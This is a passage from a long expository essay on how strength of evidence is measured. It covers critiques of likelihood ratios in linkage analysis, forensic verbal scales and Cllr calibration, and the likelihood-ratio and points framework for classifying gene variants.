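The statistic therefore distinguishes balanced data from no data, but it lacks the zero that Vieland and Seok want. It cannot fall below 1, because a maximum can never be smaller than an average, and it equals 1 when there are no data, because every likelihood ratio is then 1. Vieland and Seok instead give its range as starting at 0, approached only as the relevant information disappears. Taking the statistic's logarithm would move its minimum to 0, but would also change what counts as twice as much evidence.

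A deeper problem is that the fair coin's likelihood cancels out of the calculation, because it is the denominator of both the maximum and the average. The result measures how precisely the data determine the probability of heads within the range from 0 to ½, which depends mostly on the number of tosses. In 1,000 tosses, 400 heads give a value of 12.9 and 300 heads give 13.8. But the likelihood ratio for the best-fitting bias over a fair coin is about 560 million in the first case and more than 10³⁵ in the second.

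The difference can also affect whether data count as evidence for or against linkage. Vieland and Seok (2016) compare two linkage datasets, one with 17 recombinations in 50 offspring and one with 32 in 85. The maximum likelihood ratios are 13.5 and 13.8, so both datasets seem to support linkage about equally. On the alternative statistic, the first is evidence for linkage and the second is evidence against it. Vieland and Seok present this as a distinction that the usual methods miss. However, if every recombination fraction below ½ is equally plausible, the Bayes factors are 4.4 and 3.6, both in favour of linkage. A geneticist who accepted that prior but followed the alternative statistic would lower the odds of linkage after seeing the second dataset, when Bayes' theorem raises them.

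The intuitions behind the programme are also questionable. Vieland and Seok expect five tails in a row to add more evidence of bias after two earlier tails than after 100. By the same Bayes factor, the five tails multiply the odds of bias by 14 after two tails and by 30 after 100, because 100 tails have already made a strong bias likely. The intuition may be about the probability of bias, which can hardly rise once 100 tails have made a fair coin almost impossible. The five tails also raise the alternative statistic less after two tails (by 2.3) than after 100 (by 2.5), contrary to the intuition.

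### Adding a third hypothesis

A defender of likelihood ratios can answer the argument about zero without a new statistic. A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, and a score of zero means only that the data do not favour one over the other. Similarly, two runners can be level after 10 metres or after 10 kilometres. The gap between them is zero in both cases, and it is not meant to measure how far they have run.

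The evaluators can see what they learned from 500 passes by adding a third hypothesis, that the model passes half of the items. Five passes in ten favour a rate of 0.5 over 0.8 by (0.25/0.16)⁵, or about 9 to 1. With 500 passes in 1,000, the exponent is 500 and the ratio is about 10⁹⁷ to 1. By symmetry, the ratios favouring 0.5 over 0.2 are the same. The evaluators could not have measured this evidence against both original hypotheses by comparing them only with each other.

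This answers the objection that likelihood ratios do not reflect the growing evidence. It also covers the harder case in which one of the two hypotheses was assumed to be true, because the third hypothesis can be a different model, such as a coin whose probability of heads drifts.

But someone has to think of the third hypothesis, and a reader who sees only "0 bits" has no hint that one is needed. Reporting the number of items and the observed pass rate would give one. This remedy fits a distinction that Vieland and Seok mention. In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the balance of the evidence from the weight of an argument, which grows with every relevant observation, whichever side it favours. (Good's "weight of evidence" is closer to Keynes's balance.) A log ratio measures the balance between two hypotheses, and there is no obvious reason why it should also measure the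 amount of relevant data.

The reply does not address the unit. Even if 0 bits always means that the data favour neither hypothesis, 8 bits could still be more evidence in one problem than in another.

### Hacking, Royall and constant meaning

In 1965, the philosopher Ian Hacking stated the "law of likelihood", which holds that data support one hypothesis over another if the likelihood ratio of the first to the second is above 1. In a 1972 review of a book on likelihood by the geneticist A. W. F. Edwards, Hacking doubted that the size of the ratio could be compared between problems, because no argument showed that a given step always "means the same". Vieland (2017), in *Measurement of Statistical Evidence*, accepts this objection but thinks that proper calibration could overcome it.

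Royall, who proposed the urn comparison, and the statistician Jeffrey Blume take the opposite view, that a given ratio represents the same strength of evidence everywhere. Bayes' theorem supports them in one respect, since a given ratio multiplies the odds by the same factor in every problem. The probability of a misleading ratio of a given size also has the same upper limit in every problem. Morton applied this limit to linkage. If the genes are unlinked, the probability of a ratio of 1,000 or more in favour of linkage is at most 1 in 1,000.

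Hacking could accept both facts and still ask why an equal change in the odds should be an equal amount of evidence. But his doubt has force only if evidence is something more than a change in the odds, and anyone who thinks it is must explain what more it is. Kelvin could check his calculations against gas thermometers, whereas Vieland's group has only intuitions about coins and has not shown independently that two equal likelihood ratios can represent unequal evidence.

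Royall and Blume's claim is therefore right, in a limited but useful sense, for exact hypotheses. It is weaker for the numbers that geneticists usually report, because a maximized LOD score does not multiply the odds by a known factor, and a Bayes factor does so only for someone who accepts its prior distribution.

### Ordinal and stronger readings

Philosophers discuss the same issue in terms of confirmation, the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis. Branden Fitelson showed that several well-known arguments about confirmation work with only some measures of it. One response is to treat the measures as ordinal, so that only the ranking of pieces of evidence matters.

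On that reading, the likelihood ratio, its logarithm and Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure are equivalent. But they disagree about how much more evidence two passes in the ten-item test provide than one:

| Measure | One pass | Two passes | Two passes compared with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 16 | 4 times |
| Weight of evidence | 2 bits | 4 bits | 2 times |
| Kemeny and Oppenheim | 0.60 | 0.88 | 1.5 times |

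Anyone who says that two passes are twice as much evidence as one needs a reason to prefer the middle row. Good's requirement that independent evidence should be additive is such a reason, but someone who treats the measures as purely ordinal need not accept it.

Comparing evidence between problems may take more than an ordinal reading. If the numbers only rank evidence within each problem, a different increasing function could rescale each problem's numbers without changing those rankings. A result of 8 bits on a programming suite could then rank above or below a result of 6 bits on a chemistry suite. Ranking the two requires a common standard, and for likelihood ratios the obvious candidate is the factor by which each result multiplies the odds in its own problem. By that standard, the 8-bit result is stronger by a factor of exactly 4.

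## The verbal scale of forensic science and how its numbers are checked

Forensic scientists often have to put different kinds of evidence on one scale, because a single trial may involve DNA, broken glass and a shoeprint. European guidelines ask them to express each finding as a likelihood ratio between the prosecution's account and the defence's, and many add a verbal label for the court. Some also test their methods on cases where they already know the truth, to check whether a reported ratio of 100 occurs about 100 times as often when the prosecution's account is true as when the defence's is.

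### Labels that reach a million

Ian Evett adapted the first verbal scale for forensic science from Jeffreys's book in 1987, according to Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues' *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory* (2016). The Association of Forensic Science Providers, which represents laboratories in Britain and Ireland, published a six-grade scale in 2009. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) included almost the same scale in its 2015 guideline on evaluative reporting. Marquis and colleagues proposed a shorter scale for their institute in Lausanne. The Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for England and Wales, *Forensic science activities* (2026), contains another scale.

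| Likelihood ratio | ENFSI | Marquis and colleagues | Forensic Science Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | weak (from 2) | weak or limited | no more probable |
| 3 to 10 | weak | weak or limited | slightly more probable |
| 10 to 100 | moderate | moderate | more probable |
| 100 to 1,000 | moderately strong | strong | much more probable |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | strong | very strong | very much more probable |
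| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | very strong | extremely strong | no label |
| above 1,000,000 | extremely strong | extremely strong | no label |

The Association's limits, which NSW Public Defenders reproduce in slides on jurors and expert evidence, are the same as ENFSI's except that "weak or limited" begins just above 1. Most of the grades cover 10 decibans, twice as wide as Jeffreys's. His top grade, "decisive", starts at a ratio of 100, where ENFSI's "moderately strong" begins.

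The scale runs so high mainly because of DNA. Marquis and colleagues note that likelihood ratios for ordinary DNA profiles can reach a billion, while those for glass, fibres and paint rarely exceed 10,000. ENFSI considers it incorrect to use different scales for different types of evidence, so its labels have to cover both ranges. ENFSI offers the numerical limits of the labels only as an illustration, and Marquis and colleagues call all such scales conventions.

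High ratios are also useful when the prior odds are very low. If any of 100,000 men could have left a trace and nothing else points to the suspect, a ratio of 10,000, at the top of ENFSI's "strong" grade, gives only a 9% probability that he left it.

*Diagnostic Information Versus Likelihood Ratios* reports the objection that likelihood ratios in the millions are futile when human error is far more likely than coincidence to produce a false match. Suppose a DNA profile occurs in one person in a billion, but a laboratory wrongly reports a match in one comparison in 10,000 because someone contaminates or mislabels a sample. If the suspect is not the source, the probability of a reported match is about 1 in 10,000. The likelihood ratio for a reported match is therefore about 10,000, and a rarer profile would barely raise it. ENFSI acknowledges that the usual match probability leaves out such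 errors.

Even similar wording can mislead, because the same phrase can stand for different ranges. ENFSI offers an alternative set of phrases in which findings "much more probable" under one account have a likelihood ratio of 1,000 to 10,000, but in the regulator's guidance the same phrase means 100 to 1,000.

### What the standards require

The international standard for interpreting forensic evidence, ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025), does not impose any of these scales. It gives examples of opinion scales in an annex for information only. Laboratories must document their methods of interpretation, use methods suited to the purpose, and justify and record any departure from them. The methods "should be supported by relevant validation studies", where "should" marks a recommendation in ISO standards, not a requirement. The same rules apply to statistical models and human judgement.

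Other bodies have started to rely on the standard. Morrison, Biedermann and colleagues (2026) report that the European association of accreditation bodies has deleted the two forensic examples from guidance they had objected to, and now refers laboratories to ISO instead. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (Morrison, Elliot and colleagues, 2025) explains how to follow the standard with methods that laboratories have calibrated and validated under real casework conditions.

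The regulator for England and Wales sets the form of an expert's opinion according to the data available. With good data, experts should report the likelihood ratio itself, to two significant figures if it is 10 or more. With limited data, they should give its order of magnitude and a label. Experts who rely only on experience should give a label and say that it rests on experience, and nobody may convert that label into a number. ENFSI is stricter and wants experts to assign numerical probabilities even when they rely on experience, and to choose the label afterwards.

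An expert's "much more probable" may stand for a calculated likelihood ratio of 300 or for an impression with no number. A court can combine the ratio with other evidence by Bayes' theorem, but not the impression. The regulator's rule at least avoids false precision.

### Ratios close to 1

The Royal Statistical Society's *Communicating and Interpreting Statistical Evidence* describes a case in which an English court misjudged evidence with a likelihood ratio close to 1. A jury convicted Barry George of murder after hearing that his coat carried a single particle of firearm residue. The expert later accepted that such a finding was improbable on either side's account. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because the jury had not heard that the particle was "completely inconclusive". At the retrial the judge excluded the particle and the jury acquitted George.

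The regulator says experts should report that any ratio from 1 to about 3 does not help to decide between the two accounts. This guards against reading too much into a rough estimate, but it can hide the combined strength of several weak findings. Five independent findings, each with a ratio of 2.5, have a combined ratio of 98. An expert who assessed them one by one would report that none of them helps, although together they nearly reach "much more probable".

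### How people read the labels

The psychologist Kristy Martire and her colleagues tested whether lay people understand the labels as experts intend. In their procedure, described in slides from NSW Public Defenders, participants read the facts of a case and say whether the defendant is more likely to be guilty or not guilty, and how many times more likely. They then read the expert's evidence and answer again. The factor by which their odds change is the likelihood ratio they have in effect given the evidence, as in the study of language models' changes of belief.

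Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013), in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, ran two such experiments comparing numbers with the Association's labels. The participants were undergraduates and people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports* gives the ratios as 4.5 ("weak or limited"), 450 ("moderately strong") and 495,000 ("very strong"). Participants who read 4.5 thought the defendant slightly more likely to be guilty than before. Those who read "weak or limited" support thought guilt less likely than before, although the expert meant the same ratio.

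Martire calls this the weak evidence effect. Perhaps people take "weak" as a judgment of the prosecution's case, or expect an expert called by the prosecution to have stronger evidence. The strength of the evidence alone can't explain the effect, because the number did not produce it.

A follow-up experiment with 404 students and online participants used a summary of a burglary trial and presented the likelihood ratio as a number, in words, in a table or on a visual scale. Numbers changed people's beliefs by closest to the intended amount and were the least prone to the weak evidence effect. In another experiment, however, 541 people recruited online judged DNA or shoeprint evidence that an expert explained with a likelihood ratio, a verbal label or the probability of a coincidental match. Their verdicts tracked the strength of the DNA evidence in every format, but tracked the strength of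 the shoeprint evidence only when the expert gave the probability of a coincidental match. People may already have an idea of how good each kind of evidence is, and a ratio does not easily change it.

Marquis and colleagues describe a study in which lawyers compared several verbal scales, and none noticed that one scale expressed the probability of guilt-related claims instead of the probability of the findings. This error is known as the prosecutor's fallacy. Users of LOD scores also make it when they read a score of 3 as odds of 1,000 to 1.

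To avoid both problems, Marquis and colleagues would first state which side the findings support, then call the support weak in a separate sentence. They would also include a table of how the findings change several prior probabilities. In their example, an examiner finds a ratio of 10 in favour of the claim that a stranger, not Mr Jones, signed a document. This raises the probability that a stranger signed from 10% to 53%, from 50% to 91%, or from 90% to 99%. The table shows that "weak" evidence can matter a great deal, and that the examiner isn't deciding who signed.

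### Testing ratios on known cases

A verbal label is misleading if the likelihood ratio it describes is wrong. The regulator wants experts to take proficiency tests, in which the organisers know the right answer, but one of its definitions of calibration is agreement with other experts. Experts can agree perfectly while all exaggerating by a factor of 100, and only a test of empirical calibration would expose the error.

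The test needs two sets of comparisons, one in which both items came from the same source and one in which they came from different sources. The method reports a ratio for each comparison without access to the answer. As in the ten-item test, a reported ratio of *r* should occur *r* times as often among same-source comparisons as among different-source ones. If the method reports ratios of about 100 for 5% of same-source comparisons and 1% of different-source ones, it should have reported a ratio of 5 for those comparisons.

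This comparison works only if each range of ratios contains enough cases. Testers therefore often summarize all the ratios in one figure, the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-source comparisons + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-source comparisons]

The formula starts from even prior odds, so a likelihood ratio of LR gives the same-source hypothesis a probability of LR/(1 + LR). The penalty for one report is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the report implies for the true hypothesis, so a confident mistake gets a far larger penalty than a cautious one. A ratio of 3 implies a 75% probability that the items share a source. The penalty is then 0.42 bits if they do and 2 bits if they don't.

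A method that always reports a ratio of 1 gives the truth a probability of ½ every time. The penalty for each comparison is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, so the method's Cllr is 1. A perfect method's Cllr would approach 0. A Cllr above 1 means that, from even odds, a court would do better to ignore the method.

### Poor calibration and poor discrimination

A method can have a high Cllr because it cannot tell the two kinds of comparison apart, or because its ratios are too large or too small. Monotone regression separates these faults by keeping the order in which the method ranked the comparisons and replacing its ratios with those that best fit the known answers.

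The invented test below has four same-source and four different-source comparisons, ranked by the ratio that the method reported.

| Truth | Reported ratio | Cost in bits | Ratio after regression | Cost after regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same source | 1,000 | 0.001 | infinite | 0 |
| same source | 300 | 0.005 | infinite | 0 |
| different sources | 100 | 6.66 | 2 | 1.58 |
| same source | 30 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.58 |
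| same source | 1/10 | 3.46 | 2 | 0.58 |
| different sources | 1/30 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| different sources | 1/300 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| different sources | 1/1,000 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

The penalties average 0.88 bits for the same-source comparisons and 1.68 bits for the different-source comparisons, so the Cllr, which is the mean of the two, is 1.28. The method ranked most of the comparisons correctly, but it performs worse than one that always reports a likelihood ratio of 1, which has a Cllr of 1.

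The regression works as follows:

1. Write 1 for each same-source comparison and 0 for each different-source one, from the lowest reported ratio to the highest. This gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1.
2. These values should never fall as the reported ratio rises. Where they do, replace the values on either side of the fall with their average, and repeat until no fall remains. Here the middle values 1, 1, 0 all become ⅔.
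3. Treat each value as a probability and convert it to odds. The test has equal numbers of both kinds, so the prior odds are even and these odds are the new ratios. A probability of ⅔ gives a ratio of 2.

The Cllr after regression is 0.34. This part of the original Cllr reflects poor discrimination, because removing it would require changing the order of the ratios. The remaining 0.94 reflects poor calibration.

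The infinite ratios in the table mean only that there were no counterexamples among eight comparisons. A gentler correction divides every weight of evidence by three, which turns a ratio of 1,000 into 10 and one of 30 into 3.1. It lowers the Cllr from 1.28 to 0.70. If the correction held up on new cases, 30 decibans reported by this method would amount to about 10 decibans of evidence.

### Cadaver dogs in 354 trials

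The Royal Statistical Society reports a test with real data. A woman disappeared during a sailing trip, and a police dog trained to detect human remains signalled at a mattress on the yacht. Little was known about how reliable such dogs were, so Oesterhelweg and colleagues tested three of them in a study published in 2008. Each trial used six jars of carpet squares. In most trials one square had absorbed the scent of a corpse, and in the others none had. The handlers did not know which jar, if any, held a scented square.

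| | Scent present | Scent absent |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 224 | 4 |
| No signal | 11 | 115 |
| Total | 235 | 119 |

The dogs signalled in 95.3% of trials with the scent and 3.4% of trials without it. A signal therefore has a likelihood ratio of 28 in favour of the scent being present, and silence has a ratio of 21 in favour of its absence. ENFSI labels both ratios "moderate". The Cllr is 0.24, but it was calculated on the same trials as the ratios, so only new trials could confirm that the ratios are well calibrated.

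If the handlers had instead claimed a ratio of 1,000 for a signal, they would have exaggerated the evidence 35-fold. The Cllr would have risen only to 0.31, however, because it penalizes the exaggeration only in the four trials with a false alarm. The Cllr can therefore be low even when the highest ratios are badly inflated, and those are the ones most likely to persuade a court.

The ratio is also uncertain because it rests on four false alarms. If the trials were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate would be 0.9% to 8.4%, giving ratios from about 103 down to 11. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the same three dogs did all the trials. Results from carpet squares in jars may also not hold for a mattress on a yacht. Morrison, a forensic scientist, argues for this kind of reason that methods need validation under casework conditions. *A guideline for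 the validation of likelihood ratio methods* proposes a protocol for validating methods that compare a trace, such as a fingermark, with a possible source, such as a finger.

### How many cases are enough

Forensic statisticians disagree about whether a small test can measure calibration at all. Monotone regression is a problem in small tests because it fits its corrections to the same cases it then scores. A method that assigns ratios at random has no information, so the best possible correction would turn every ratio into 1, for a Cllr of 1. But in a test with one same-source and one different-source comparison, the method will rank them correctly half the time by luck, and the regression will then lower its Cllr to 0. The corrected Cllr therefore averages 0.5 in such a test, and 0.65 in a test with two comparisons of each kind. Because these averages are too low, the difference between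 the original and corrected Cllr overstates the calibration error on average.

Critics conclude that the gap between the two costs may be due almost entirely to chance when a method has already been calibrated on other data. They prefer to fit a simple correction, with one or two adjustable numbers, to one set of cases and test it on another. Others continue to use measures built on the regression because it makes few assumptions about the form of the error. The problem is smaller in larger tests, so the choice matters most for types of evidence with few known cases.

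A small test provides little information about very large ratios, whatever measure is used. If the dogs had given no false alarms in the 119 trials without the scent, their true false-alarm rate could still have been 2.5%, which would give a ratio of about 38. The limit that Morton applied to linkage implies that a well-calibrated method will report a ratio of a million or more in at most one in a million different-source comparisons, so checking such ratios directly takes millions of comparisons. Laboratories can get many comparisons from a modest collection, since samples from 1,000 people form 499,500 different-source pairs. But each person appears in 999 of them, so one unusual sample can affect all 999. Above some size, ratios depend on a statistical model that nobody has checked at that extreme.

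### Whose likelihood ratio is it?

Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, criticized the practice of giving courts an expert's likelihood ratio to multiply by their own prior odds. Bayes' theorem describes how one person should update their beliefs, so the prior odds, likelihood ratio and posterior odds must all be that person's own. Multiplying a juror's prior odds by an expert's ratio gives odds that are neither the juror's nor the expert's.

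In the yacht case, an expert might report a ratio of 28, but a juror who thinks that old food or fish on a boat would cause false alarms 10% of the time should use a ratio of 9.5. Lund and Iyer therefore want experts to show how the ratio changes under a range of reasonable models and assumptions, rather than offer a single number as if theory required the court to accept it.

Defenders of likelihood ratios reply that experts do not expect courts to adopt their numbers automatically. Courts often rely on other people's measurements, and jurors can question an expert's ratio as they can question a blood test. A range of ratios is open to the same objection, because someone has to decide which models are reasonable. Existing guidance partly addresses Lund and Iyer's concern. ENFSI asks experts to explore how sensitive their ratio is to the probabilities they assigned, and the regulator asks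 them to judge whether the likely range of expert opinion is narrow, medium or broad.

Lund and Iyer are right about the theorem, but calibration tests narrow the gap between the expert's ratio and the juror's. A juror can treat the reported ratio itself as the evidence and ask how often the method gives a ratio of 28 when each account is true. If it does so 28 times as often under one account as under the other, and the juror accepts that the present case resembles the test cases, the juror's own ratio is also 28. Whether the case does resemble them remains open, and a juror who knows about boats may have relevant knowledge.

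### What is absolute about the scale

Marquis and colleagues write that a ratio of 1,000 for glass has the same evidential value as a ratio of 1,000 for DNA. In their experience, people often call the glass result strong and the DNA result poor because DNA usually gives higher ratios. People also mistakenly treat a ratio as a fixed property of the trace, when it depends on the two accounts being compared and the circumstances of the case.

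The likelihood ratio depends on who else might have left the trace, as well as on the trace itself. Men inherit most of the Y chromosome from their fathers almost unchanged, so brothers usually share a Y-chromosome DNA profile. If one unrelated man in 2,000 has the profile found at a crime scene, a match gives a ratio of 2,000 in favour of the suspect over an unrelated man, but only about 1 in favour of the suspect over his brother. Both ratios are correct, and each multiplies the odds between its own pair of hypotheses.

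The hypotheses can also concern different levels of the case. ENFSI describes a suspect accused of kicking in a double-glazed window. The examiner expects to find many glass fragments on his clothes, from both sheets, but finds only two, both matching the same sheet. If one window in 20 has glass of that type, the likelihood ratio for the fragments coming from this window rather than some other is 20, which is "moderate" support.

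The court probably wants to know whether the suspect kicked the window. Suppose that only one kicker in 1,000 would end up with so little glass, all from one sheet, and that 4% of people who were nowhere near the window carry two stray fragments from a single source. One in 20 of those people would have fragments that match the window, which is 0.2% of the whole group. The ratio is then 0.1% to 0.2%, or 2 to 1 in favour of the suspect having been nowhere near the window. ENFSI warns examiners not to switch from the second question to the first after seeing the result.

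## Evidence grades for gene variants

Clinical geneticists graded evidence in words before matching likelihood ratios to the grades, whereas forensic scientists started with the ratios and attached words to them. In 2015, the geneticists agreed on four grades of evidence that a gene variant causes disease, with rules for combining the grades but no numbers. In 2018, another group worked out which likelihood ratios would fit those rules.

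A variant is a difference from the usual DNA sequence, and most are harmless. When a laboratory finds an unfamiliar variant in a patient, it has to judge whether that variant can cause the disease. Doctors may use this judgment to change the patient's treatment, or to stop monitoring relatives who lack the variant.

### The 2015 rules

Richards, Aziz and colleagues (2015), in *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants*, wrote the rules for two professional bodies, the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) and the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG). They drew on the protocols of eleven laboratories and listed 28 criteria. Sixteen of these are evidence that a variant is pathogenic, meaning that it causes disease:

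| Grade | Criteria | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 1 | the variant should disable the gene, and disabling this gene is known to cause the disease |
| Strong | 4 | a well-established laboratory test shows a damaging effect |
| Moderate | 6 | the variant is absent from databases of the general population |
| Supporting | 5 | several prediction programs agree that the variant is harmful |

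The other twelve criteria are evidence that a variant is benign. Two strong criteria, or one strong and three moderate, make a variant "pathogenic". Three moderate criteria make it "likely pathogenic". If the evidence is too weak or contradictory, the variant is of "uncertain significance". The two remaining classes are "likely benign" and "benign".

Richards and colleagues defined "likely" as more than 90% certain and admitted that the figure was arbitrary. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had used 95%, but Richards and colleagues thought doctors and patients would tolerate slightly more error. Most voters at a workshop wanted a points system, but the group rejected it because points would imply a quantitative understanding of the criteria that science did not yet support.

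The classes caught on. *Is ‘likely pathogenic’ really 90% likely?* cites a survey in which 62 of 65 laboratories used them.

### Odds that fit the rules

In *Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework* (2018), Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether the 2015 committee's rules were consistent with Bayes' theorem, a question the committee had not considered. They gave each grade of evidence a likelihood ratio, assumed that the criteria were independent so that the ratios could be multiplied, and set each grade's ratio to a fixed power of the one below. When that power was 2, many of the rules for the same class gave identical odds.

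Under the committee's rules, a variant is "likely pathogenic" if it meets three moderate criteria, two moderate and two supporting, or one moderate and four supporting. Each combination after the first replaces one more moderate criterion with two supporting ones. If the three combinations are equally strong evidence, the likelihood ratio for a moderate criterion must be the square of the ratio for a supporting one.

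The rules don't fix the size of the ratios, which also depends on the prior probability. The published values can be reconstructed in four steps:

1. A variant with no evidence either way is "uncertain", a class that runs from 10% to 90%. The prior probability must therefore be at least 10%. Tavtigian and colleagues used 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, which is also about right if a laboratory finds ten variants in a patient and one is the cause.
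2. Three moderate criteria have to raise the probability to 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. Together they must multiply the odds by 81.
3. One moderate criterion therefore has a ratio of ∛81, or 4.33.
4. Squaring gives 18.7 for "strong", and squaring again gives 350 for "very strong". The square root of 4.33 gives 2.08 for "supporting".

| Grade | Likelihood ratio | Decibans | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2.08 | 3.2 | 1 |
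| Moderate | 4.33 | 6.4 | 2 |
| Strong | 18.7 | 12.7 | 4 |
| Very strong | 350 | 25.4 | 8 |

The points come from *Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines*, by Tavtigian, Boucher and Biesecker. They are proportional to the logarithm of the odds, so a point is a unit of weight of evidence, like the deciban. Evidence that a variant is benign has negative points.

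The ratios are sensitive to both the prior probability and the probability used to define "likely". If the committee had defined "likely" as 95% certain, the ratio for "very strong" would be about 950 instead of 350. With the original 90% but a prior of 25%, it would be 81.

### One variant, and two rules that don't fit

Suppose a laboratory test shows that a variant damages a protein. The variant lies in a critical region of that protein and is absent from population databases.

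| Evidence added | Ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.11 | 10% |
| Damage in a laboratory test (strong) | 18.7 | 2.08 | 67.5% |
| Critical region (moderate) | 4.33 | 9.0 | 90.0% |
| Absent from databases (moderate) | 4.33 | 38.9 | 97.5% |

The variant is "likely pathogenic" by the 2015 rules and by its probability. If the patient is then found to have another genetic cause for the disease, that counts as "supporting" evidence that this variant is benign. Dividing the odds by 2.08 lowers the probability to 94.9%, which is still "likely pathogenic". Under the 2015 rules, a laboratory might call the evidence contradictory and the variant uncertain, since the rules don't define how much contrary evidence is needed to make a variant uncertain.

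Two strong criteria also have a combined ratio of 350 and a probability of 97.5%, but the rules classify that variant as "pathogenic". Tavtigian and colleagues required more than 99% for this class, a threshold they took from earlier work on cancer genes. The opposite error occurs with one very strong and one moderate criterion, which have a combined ratio of 1,514 and a probability of 99.4%, but the rules classify the variant as only "likely pathogenic".

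These were the only two of 18 combinations that did not fit, and no prior and set of odds made all 18 consistent. The second misfit can be seen without calculation, because one very strong and two supporting criteria make a variant "pathogenic" but one very strong and one moderate do not, although elsewhere two supporting criteria can replace a moderate one. Tavtigian and colleagues worried more about the first misfit, because overstating the evidence that a variant is pathogenic seemed more likely to cause serious clinical errors.

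The good fit shows that the committee combined evidence in a nearly consistent way, but not that a damaging laboratory result is 18.7 times as common among pathogenic variants as among benign ones. Tavtigian and colleagues also gave every criterion in a grade the same ratio, though they accepted that this might be wrong. Testing either the 18.7 figure or the use of one ratio per grade requires variants whose status is already known.

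### Grading prediction software

*Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations* (Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues, 2022) used variants already classified as pathogenic or benign to grade thirteen prediction programs. The programs score missense variants, which replace one amino acid in a protein with another. Under the 2015 rules, their predictions could count as "supporting" evidence at most.

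The known variants came from ClinVar, a public archive of classifications by laboratories and other groups. Pejaver and colleagues selected rare missense variants classified there as pathogenic, likely pathogenic, benign or likely benign. They removed any known to be in the programs' training data, which left 11,834 variants in 1,914 genes.

Pejaver and colleagues estimated the prior probability that a variant is pathogenic from 363,894 rare variants in gnomAD, a database of the general population. They didn't use ClinVar for this because pathogenic variants are overrepresented in it. They repeatedly picked a known pathogenic variant and removed its closest match from the gnomAD set. When the good matches ran out, they had removed 4.41% of the set, which was their estimate of the share that was pathogenic.

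Reaching 90% from a lower prior takes stronger evidence, so Pejaver and colleagues raised the ratios for the four grades to 2.41, 5.79, 33.5 and 1,124.

They then calculated a local likelihood ratio for each score *s*:

lr(*s*) = density of pathogenic variants at *s* / density of benign variants at *s*

They estimated the likelihood ratio at a given score by counting the variants in a narrow window around it that held at least 100 known variants. Suppose there are 4,000 pathogenic and 8,000 benign variants in total, and a window contains 80 of the pathogenic variants and 20 of the benign ones. The ratio is (80/4,000)/(20/8,000) = 8, which counts as "moderate" evidence and raises the probability that a variant is pathogenic from 4.41% to 27%.

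A simpler method would compute one ratio for all scores above a cut-off. But a score just above the cut-off would then get credit for evidence that comes mostly from much higher scores. Pejaver and colleagues also allowed for sampling error. A grade begins only where the lower 95% confidence bound on the local ratio reaches the required value and stays there for all higher scores. For REVEL, a program that combines the scores of several others, this gave:

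| REVEL score | Grade |
|---|---|
| 0.932 or more | strong, pathogenic |
| 0.773 to 0.932 | moderate, pathogenic |
| 0.644 to 0.773 | supporting, pathogenic |
| 0.290 to 0.644 | none |
| 0.183 to 0.290 | supporting, benign |
| 0.016 to 0.183 | moderate, benign |
| 0.003 to 0.016 | strong, benign |
| 0.003 or less | very strong, benign |

Four of the thirteen programs could provide strong evidence that a variant is pathogenic, two grades above the old limit. Some existing cut-offs were badly wrong. For example, the developers of the program CADD recommended treating scores of 20 or more as a sign of harm, but the local likelihood ratio at 20 was 0.157, which is moderate evidence that a variant is benign.

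Pejaver and colleagues checked the thresholds on 9,114 variants that entered ClinVar later. Every range of scores had at least the likelihood ratio its grade required, except in one program, where a range fell slightly short of "moderate".

### The revision replaces the words with points

ACMG, AMP and two partner organisations are now replacing the 2015 rules with the points system that the original committee rejected. The draft, version 4.0, keeps the five classes, but ACMG says its evidence codes have whole-number strengths instead of the old grades. *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification* (Laner, 2026) gives the point ranges for the classes, and ELLA's *Adapt to ACMG Sequence Variant Classification (SVC) 4.0*, a planning note for laboratory software, gives the subdivisions of "uncertain". The probabilities below assume a prior of 10% and a likelihood ratio of 2.08 per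 point.

| Class | Points | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic | 10 or more | 99.4% or more |
| Likely pathogenic | 6 to 9 | 90% to 98.8% |
| Uncertain, high | 4 to 5 | 68% to 81% |
| Uncertain, mid | 2 to 3 | 32% to 50% |
| Uncertain, low | 0 to 1 | 10% to 19% |
| Likely benign | −1 to −3 | 5.1% to 1.2% |
| Benign | −4 or less | 0.6% or less |

The revisers have changed some standards along with the notation. They raised the limit for "benign" from a 0.1% probability of causing disease to 1%, so the label requires −4 points instead of −7. In the earlier draft that ELLA's developers worked from, absence from population databases no longer earns points. Under that rule, the variant in the worked example would drop from 8 points to 6 and only just remain "likely pathogenic".

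In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues describe a pilot in which laboratories classified 30 variants from the same supplied evidence. When the classes were merged into pathogenic, uncertain and benign, agreement was above 90% for 28 of the variants. But more than a fifth of the curators disagreed with the result for four variants, three of which had reached "likely benign" on a single negative point. As in forensic science, agreement between experts does not show that the probabilities are right.

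The draft was still in testing in mid-2026. ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026) reports that a third pilot started on 14 July, and ClinGen warns that the calculator is not for clinical use.

### When a point means the same thing

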